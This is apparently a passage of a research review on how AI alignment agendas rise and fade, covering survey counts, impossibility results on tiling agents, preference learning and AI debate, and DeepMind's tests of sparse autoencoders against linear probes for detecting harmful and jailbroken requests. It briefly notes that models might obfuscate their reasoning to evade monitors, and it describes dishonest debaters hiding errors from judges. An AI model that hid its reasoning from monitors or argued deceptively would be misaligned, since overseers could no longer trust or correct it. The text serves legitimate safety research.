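The two agendas are not quite the same, however. The 2023 plan included penalising a model for reasoning that looked dangerous. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* warns that this kind of pressure may lead models to obfuscate their reasoning, which would make it useless to a monitor. A count of papers cannot show both that the general idea had spread and that one of its original methods had become suspect.

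Steven Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, hoping to give an AI something similar. His work had an entry in the 2023 review but not in the first version of the 2024 review. Byrnes mentioned this in a comment and linked to an account of his current work, and the reviewers restored the entry. They renamed it in 2025. Without the comment, his uninterrupted research would have looked like one agenda that ended in 2024 and another that began in 2025. *Methodology* therefore warns readers not to treat the omission of a paper or researcher as strong evidence about its relevance.

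Other agendas did disappear. Concept extrapolation, Stuart Armstrong's attempt to make an AI extend human concepts sensibly to new situations, was gone by 2024. Question-answer counterfactual intervals, a proposal to define an AI's goal entirely in formal mathematics, was gone by 2025. Shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of separate influences learned in training, disappeared more gradually. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, counted four to six people working on it. By 2024 the reviewers were writing of its "descendents" and calling it more of an empirical machine-learning agenda. In 2025 it had no entry, but Alex Turner, one of its two main proponents, was listed under Google DeepMind and two newer topics.

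Small theoretical agendas often lasted longer. Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents had two staff in 2023 and three in 2024, and produced six listed outputs in 2025. Work on tiling agents, which dates from 2013, had an entry in the 2025 review but not in the two earlier ones.

The reviewers keep a list of inactive work, which they call the Graveyard. Arb Research says it tracks things that "didn't pan out", but it puts an agenda in the Graveyard if the agenda is known to be inactive, whatever the reason. In 2024 the list contained the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's agent foundations team, "old-school OpenAI" with the names of people who had left, David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, and one group's research on how language models interact. Only the last of these, which had about four staff in 2023, was a line of work rather than an organisation or team, and the list gives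 no reason why it stopped. Krueger's laboratory was also listed as active in the same review, at the Mila institute in Montreal. The reviewers noted that some of MIRI's team were continuing elsewhere, and in 2025 agent foundations had an entry with ten outputs.

### Work that no count includes

The 2024 and 2025 reviews use only public information. The 2023 review also drew on private correspondence, but it left out secret work. MIRI kept most of its 2017 programme private, so a count of its papers would not have shown how the programme grew or when it failed. The reviews also miss discussions in shared documents and chat groups. Arb Research says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which people can already write a paper, so an early and confused idea can be proposed and abandoned without appearing in a review.

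Other surveys define the field differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and includes work against deliberate misuse of AI, which Arb Research leaves out. A survey limited to these companies would show a decline if a topic moved from them to universities.

### Interviews and surveys

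Researchers may lose faith in an idea long before they stop publishing on it, and interviews can reveal this. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability, tests of models' behaviour, and governance. When McLean asked about the movement's mistakes, one common answer was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument.

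This fits a turn away from theory, but the sample favoured that result. McLean chose people for their seniority, their variety of background and opinion, and how easy they were to reach. He approached members of MIRI, the organisation most associated with theoretical work, but none was available, and many of the people he did interview criticised it. His numbers are also minimums, because if seven people expressed a view, the other ten may never have discussed it. Even in a random sample where everybody answered, 7 out of 17 would be compatible with a true figure between about 18% and 67%.

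Surveys can reach more people, and AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, ran one among alignment researchers. But any survey of the field's current members misses the people who gave up and left, which is a weakness when studying abandonment. Showing how opinions change would require surveying the same people repeatedly, and McLean spoke to each person once.

Unlike counts, interviews sometimes reveal researchers' reasons. Seven of McLean's respondents expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models. Two of the seven thought researchers should focus on that possibility however likely it was, because they can study language models now but cannot study a system nobody has invented. A researcher who reasons this way might drop an older idea while still thinking it was correct and might later be confirmed.

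### Dates and causes

Counts can help explain a change at most by dating it for comparison with other events, and the reviews date changes too coarsely for most such comparisons. They estimated about 30 staff for OpenAI's Superalignment project in 2023 and 10–50 for its continuation in 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, but the figures do not reflect this. A reader objected when the reviewers placed only the team's name in the Graveyard, and the reviewers replied that others at OpenAI and elsewhere were continuing the agenda.

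An accurate date for a topic's decline doesn't show why it declined. Shard theory's disappearance between 2024 and 2025 could have happened because its theoretical side had stalled, because its proponents had found that experiments on language models brought quicker results, or because its useful parts had moved into other agendas. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what Turner and his colleagues thought when they changed direction.

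The reviews also began too late to cover many of the best-known cases. Interest in impact measures and iterated amplification had faded before 2023, so none of the reviews has an entry for impact measures, or one for iterated amplification under its own name. Evidence about why it faded has to come from the technical papers and from what the researchers wrote at the time.

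## Impossibility theorems and other negative proofs

An impossibility theorem proves that certain premises cannot all be true, but not which one to give up. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never printing the word "fire". Programmers still prove things about individual programs, because they don't need a method that works for every program.

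A theorem refutes an idea only if the idea needs all of the theorem's premises. The 2015 proofs about utility indifference ruled out the correcting term because they applied to that exact formula. Researchers with a broader goal usually have more ways to give up a premise and keep the goal.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe tiling agents mathematically. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, the name comes from the repeating pattern that arises when each agent approves the construction of others much like itself. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb had proved in the 1950s blocked their most direct attempt to define such an agent.

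Let T be a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove that φ is true if provable only when T can already prove φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can prove that T has no proof of φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

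Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a reactor from overheating, and it takes an action only if T proves that the action will achieve this. The agent considers handing control to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

1. The agent does not know what the successor will do, because the successor will face situations that the agent has not thought through.
2. It does know the successor's rule. Whatever action b the successor takes, T will have proved that b keeps the reactor safe.
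3. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that b really will keep the reactor safe. It needs to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T allows this step only if T already proves that b is safe.

The agent would therefore have to check every action the successor might take, and an agent that could do so would have little use for a successor. The agent can avoid this by starting with a stronger system, T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses plain T, but that successor can trust only one that uses a still weaker system. An agent that began with a hundred such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, could approve a chain of at most a hundred successors.

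The Löbian obstacle rules out an agent that acts only on proof, trusts its successor on general grounds, and gives the successor a proof system as strong as its own. It leaves open safe self-modification by agents that don't meet all three conditions, and researchers first dropped the requirement that the agent act only on proof.

### Replacing proof with probability

Paul Christiano's reply started from a related theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". An extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains how Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász got round this. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a function P for the probabilities that a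 reasoner assigns to its sentences. Their condition on P is that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Christiano's reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. The reasoner assigns it almost exactly 30%, and avoids a contradiction because it doesn't know the exact figure. It is certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and thinks there is about a 30% chance that the figure is slightly below 30%.

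Yudkowsky recounts that the four spent most of a workshop proving that one version of the idea after another would not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that held up. He says that without the original goal, they would have produced only more impossibility results. He also warns that the obstacle remained. They had proved that a suitable P exists but had not shown how to compute it, and nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent would use it.

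Readers soon found difficulties with using Christiano's condition. One constructed a choice between a safe payment of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 unless a certain self-referential sentence is true. The agent gives that sentence a probability of 10%, so the gamble looks worth 9. But an agent can satisfy the condition and still always take the 5, because it is certain that it will not gamble and the condition places almost no limit on its beliefs about what would happen if it did.

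Three years later, MIRI's researchers had a version that a computer could in principle run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices. For example, if the reasoner kept pricing the statement "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for larger and larger n, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling every share, since only about one in ten would pay. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digits.

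Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. This is close to the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that relies on proof. But they called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and does not make decisions. Most of its guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite time, so an agent deciding today whether to rewrite itself would have no assurance that its current beliefs were reliable.

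Work on tiling continued on a small scale after that. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) included it in a wider set of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. The paper sketches such proofs for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

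Their simplest theorem assumes that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. An agent that chooses its whole plan of action at the start then never strictly prefers a plan that involves changing itself, because it could get the same result by behaving as the changed agent would. Demski and colleagues call this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later self. For an agent that decides case by case, they also had to assume that its separate decisions fit together well. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good, and they go on to look for weaker assumptions. Demski was doing the work unpaid when he advertised for help in *seeking collaborators*.

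Twelve years after the original paper, people were still trying to get around the obstacle. The effort was tiny by then, but the proof had prompted years of new work, so it cannot have directly caused the decline.

### Inferring what people want

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. This would be fairly easy if people always did what was best by their own standards. Since they don't, the machine has to infer both the person's rewards and the process that turns those rewards into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this process a planner and proves that behaviour alone cannot separate it from the rewards.

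Suppose that Anna always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

If Anna chooses tea over coffee, she could be rational and prefer tea, anti-rational and prefer coffee, or indifferent. All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for longer will not show which is right. But a machine that assumed she was rational would bring her tea, one that assumed she was anti-rational would bring her coffee, and one that assumed she was indifferent would have no reason to bring her anything. Any reward function at all fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, which is a model of how she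 turns rewards into actions. So whatever the machine does, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several hypotheses fit the same data, does not identify the right explanation of a person's behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a description of Anna's behaviour, any of the explanations in the table takes only a few more lines to write. And for any sensible account of a person's biases and wishes, an equally simple account reverses both, so that the person wants the opposite of what we think and is bad at getting it.

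A sensible account is also likely to be long. It would have to record, for example, how much an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay, and why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but could not prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" account, and finding one would probably solve the whole problem. In support, they point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that philosophers and economists have failed for centuries to find a simple rule.

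The theorem rules out learning people's preferences from observation and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that this was "no reason for despair". People regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it, although the theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and suggested finding the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

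Engineers were already using such an assumption. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random but choose better options more often. RLHF commonly relies on the same idea. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better answer. If β is 1 and A is better by one point, the person prefers A 73% of the time. The theorem's ambiguity is visible in the formula. Reverse the sign of β and of both rewards, and every prediction stays the same. Engineers exclude this anti-rational reading by making β positive, which no data told them to do, and few people would object.

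The assumption of noisy rationality is wrong in less obvious ways. If a confident tone sways the people comparing answers, their mistakes are not random, and a system trained on their choices will learn that they want confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such systematic biases can mislead methods based on noisy rationality. Their result therefore remained relevant to preference learning, but it gave no one a reason to stop working on it, because a rough assumption about people was enough for RLHF to make language models much more useful.

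### Debate with unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to win a game in which each answers a question and then they take turns making short statements. A judge picks the one that said the most that was true and useful. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not have to compare every destination, because each debater has an incentive to raise whatever would change the judge's mind.

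Irving and colleagues used a theorem from complexity theory to support the hypothesis that truth has the advantage in debate. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They showed that a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomical number of steps.

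Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice claims there are 170, she must also say how many lie in each half of that range, and at least one of these figures has to be wrong. Bob points to the wrong one, Alice splits that range again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

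In the counting game, however, Bob has to know which half contains the error, and finding out may be as hard as counting the primes himself. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes, Christiano and several colleagues tested debate using people as both debaters and judges. The questions included physics problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports that dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and that the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the team introduced cross-examination, which let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made a statement. That copy would not know which meaning would later be convenient.

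Researchers working on debate had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The debater picks a subclaim that would be true if the false answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater argues from the subclaim to the false answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

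Suppose the argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only guess which branch contains the error. After ten rounds of halving, the chance of having reached the error is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments either, because honest ones may be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that they also contain a mistake somewhere.

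Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a very large number that is known not to be prime, although nobody can factor it. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime with a standard test. The dishonest debater replies that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could break codes that depend on the difficulty of factoring. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would make a real debate fail, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than the test, a clue that was missing from the physics arguments.

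This was an experimental finding with an accompanying argument, not a theorem. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could see no way to tell the two kinds of argument apart, but someone else might find one. Irving and others had already noticed that debate could fail if perfect play required too much computation. The new finding was that ordinary people could often produce such failures in plain language.

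It lowered Barnes and Christiano's expectations of debate. They had hoped debate could check any conclusion supported by an argument that people could follow step by step, however large the argument was. They now thought it could be trusted only if the argument was small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They also believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments, and they turned to methods for trusting what a model had learned from data. Other researchers kept working on debate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Sam Bowman called debate between AIs with a human moderator his group's main agenda in this area, and traced it to the 2018 paper.

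### Two replies

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave up on keeping arguments short in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Under their rules, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but debaters must write out their whole argument in a form that people could check. A programmer, for example, would have to document every line of code so completely that no reasonable objection remained. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be unrealistic, because reasoning that is short for an AI can become far too long to produce when it is written in steps a person can judge.

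Prover-estimator debate makes it possible again to judge a large argument by following one short path through it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the honest side find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. At the end, a person checks one small claim. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses them if she did not.

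Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can consistently say that her overall claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true, because he is sure that exactly one is wrong. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's figure is off by only 0.1. If she argues for that subclaim in the same way, the error shrinks to 0.01, so she earns almost nothing for an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

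This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Bob can also assign slightly low probabilities to the parts of a sound argument, and if the conclusion depends on every part, these small doubts add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small ρ. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a mathematical proof of 1,000 steps, an error in any one step is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000.

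An honest prover will win if she has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims. If her only argument is unstable, she may lose even though she is right. An honest estimator can win on average against false arguments, whether or not they are stable. When the protocol fails, it therefore tends to reject true claims rather than accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep debate for questions that depend on accumulating evidence.

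Other conditions may matter more in practice. The limit on Bob's computing power in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 with three subclaims and more than a billion with ten. The procedure that constructs Bob also needs the correct answer at every step, and nobody has those answers for the questions debate is meant to settle. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find one. Sequent, a non-profit that Irving helped to found, similarly warns that debate in general is useless if practical training never reaches honest play, even if honest play would be stable once reached.

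An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it used the wrong probabilities to define stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and became co-authors. The corrected version, dated July 2026, still lists training language models under these rules as future work. Earlier experiments with simpler forms of debate had shown some gains in AI judges' accuracy on standard test questions, but they do not show whether the new protocol defeats obfuscation. Theorists have kept working on the approach, for instance in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

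### What researchers give up

Recent theorems about corrigibility have met a similar response. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ruled out a single reward function and proposed several separate ones in a strict order of priority. It also proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever stop being corrigible, then limited the question to a fixed number of steps, which makes checking feasible. Hudson's design avoids the first of these theorems by dropping one of its assumptions, and Thorstad likewise objected to the assumptions of Thornley's theorem.

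None of these results ended an agenda. If refutation had caused the decline of tiling, effort should have fallen soon after 2013, but MIRI produced its most substantial reply in 2016. Debate comes closest to an exception, because Barnes and Christiano turned to other methods after their experiments. But one of debate's original authors kept working on it, and he and his colleagues took up the obstacle that Barnes and Christiano had described.

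The people who publish negative results are often committed to solving the problem. Outsiders who think an idea is hopeless seldom spend months proving it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could trust their successors, Armstrong wanted machines to learn human values, and Christiano had co-written the debate proposal. They saw a precise obstacle as progress because it showed them which assumption to change.

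A theorem can still weaken a research agenda by limiting what the research could guarantee. Preference learning lost little, because nearly everyone would accept the assumption it needed, and the resulting systems worked well enough to sell. Tiling lost much more. Its researchers wanted to prove that an AI's goals would survive any number of rewrites, but the best replacement they found was an algorithm that is too inefficient to run and whose guarantees hold only in the limit. Debate falls between the two for now, because nobody knows how many of the arguments people care about are stable.

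## Negative experiments and bandwagons: the case of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, after an experiment in which a much simpler method did better, although nobody has proved that SAEs cannot do what researchers hoped they would. The team also suggested that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. If that is right, it is as important to explain why SAEs became popular as why work on them declined.

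### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text it processes. Researchers want to use these numbers to work out what the model is representing. They can seldom do this by examining one neuron at a time, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this to the model's limited number of neurons.

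According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent French text with the direction (1, 0), recipes with (0, 1), and legal language with (0.6, 0.8). If the model reads an English contract and represents legal language at a strength of 5, the activations are 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both neurons are active, although the text is neither French nor a recipe.

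An SAE is a separate network that tries to recover such features. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f(x), and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The SAE learns the numbers in W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the loss

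L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The SAE learns its features during training, without anyone specifying them in advance.

In the example, the SAE could rebuild (3, 4) from French at strength 3 and recipes at strength 4, or from legal language alone at strength 5. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which is correct. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate the feature's strength. If λ is 1, lowering the strength of legal language from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. Some later designs avoid this, such as the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input.

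Researchers choose λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty, themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on a small model with four layers. Raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced the number of features active at a time from about 82 to about 9, and increased the normalised reconstruction error from 0.10 to 0.25. The loss does not show which of these descriptions is closer to the concepts the model uses. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to do so.

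### The inflow of 2023 and 2024

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thinks many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped for "enumerative safety". If an SAE produced a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, researchers could check it for signs of deception or hostile plans. A less complete list might still make every other kind of interpretability research easier.

LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists an interim research report from December 2022 and Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" from October 2023 among the main early works. The second drew in many more people. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, had about 50 full-time positions. Anthropic had 17 of them and had hired 10 people in 2023. Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's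 two main goals at about that time were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them.

In late 2025, Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in Arb Research's annual survey, estimated that 50–100 people worked full-time on SAEs and related methods. That is at least as many as Anthropic had counted in the whole field 20 months earlier, although both figures are rough. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to mid-October. They warn against reading these figures as a growth curve, partly because they counted a 2024 preprint that came out at a conference in 2025 as a 2025 study.

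Much of this work aimed to reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. This error was easy to measure, but it was a doubtful guide to whether the features were right. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its improvements to training "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody can check the result this way in a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

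Researchers had some evidence that the features mattered. Anthropic doubled or removed individual features in its four-layer model and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. These changes generally had a larger effect than comparable changes to the activations. This suggested that the model was using something close to the features' directions, but left open whether those directions were more useful than ones researchers could find with fewer resources.

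### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose, a task they chose because people outside interpretability would care about it. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The weights are learned from examples that people have labelled.

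The team expected ordinary probes to do well on prompts like those in training. But an ordinary probe uses every activation, so it might also learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that used only a few SAE features would be less able to learn these, so the team predicted that it would do better on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) prompts.

For training, the team took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and used other tricks, such as a jailbreak that asked the model to play an "evil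 confidant" and a harmless task that asked it to repeat a request in capital letters. The dataset had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out of distribution.

The probes read the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model trained to follow instructions. The team measured each probe by the chance that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

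| Method | Familiar prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 worse | 0.048 worse |
| Probe on about 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Probe on one SAE feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |

Probes using five SAE features closed most of the gap on familiar prompts, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training examples. But on new prompts, the few-feature probes lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The probe on the SAE's reconstruction could use all the features at once and still did worse than the ordinary probe, so part of the reason must be that the SAE lost some information about harmful intent.

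The team wondered whether the SAEs fell short because they had been trained on general text rather than on Gemma's conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations gave similar results, as did adding the test's own prompts to the training text.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early run, a feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the correction. Smith and colleagues accept that this makes their results slightly unfair to SAEs, though they think other methods would probably have found the same problem.

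### Parallel results

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on other projects that had found SAEs disappointing for probing (Kantamneni et al.), removing dangerous knowledge from a model (Farrell et al.) and steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations (Wu et al.).

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and others ran the broadest probing comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They looked for conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce data or wrong labels. SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted SAEs to win and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found a stronger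 method to compare them with.

Some results favored SAEs. Anthropic researchers found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting dangerous biology questions, because an SAE can pick up a feature's strongest activation anywhere in a long prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that another kind of probe could often do this too. SAEs also did well at stopping a model from writing one kind of code, but Smith and colleagues considered this an easy case because the concept is so simple.

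They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and "plausibly never will". They thought the large investment had made most sense when such a transformation seemed possible, and speculated that the field was now "somewhat over invested". They kept SAEs as a tool and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main faults.

### Whether the test addressed the right hypothesis

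One reader of the post objected that the experiment had started from a human concept, whereas an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts. The model might use a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", whose correlation with harmful intent is 0.98. An SAE that correctly found this concept would still be worse at detecting harmful intent than a probe trained on human labels. The reader proposed testing whether SAE features could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading only part of it.

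This is a good objection to using the experiment as evidence that SAEs fail to find a model's concepts, but a weaker defense of their practical value. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector for harmful intent, and the linear probe was better and cheaper. The team had also committed to a prediction about unfamiliar prompts, which turned out to be wrong.

Smith and colleagues were unsure what the failure meant, and the experiment could not distinguish between three possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or blurred them together, which better training might correct. Or it may have represented misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones.

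Marks argued that SAEs are mainly an advantage when nobody can collect the right labels. He and his colleagues studied a program that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. They found the SAE features related to gender and removed their influence without using any examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession, which an ordinary probe would have needed. Simply deleting certain words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought. He still thinks interpretability is one of the very few techniques that could solve problems of this kind.

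### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a neural network. The team recommends that researchers choose a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. It also advises researchers exploring without a definite task to stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a way to test what they have found.

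The team regretted how it spent 2024. In the six months after "Towards Monosemanticity", it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable. It reduced the reconstruction error without knowing how low the error needed to be. It thought it would have progressed faster by trying SAEs on practical tasks from the start.

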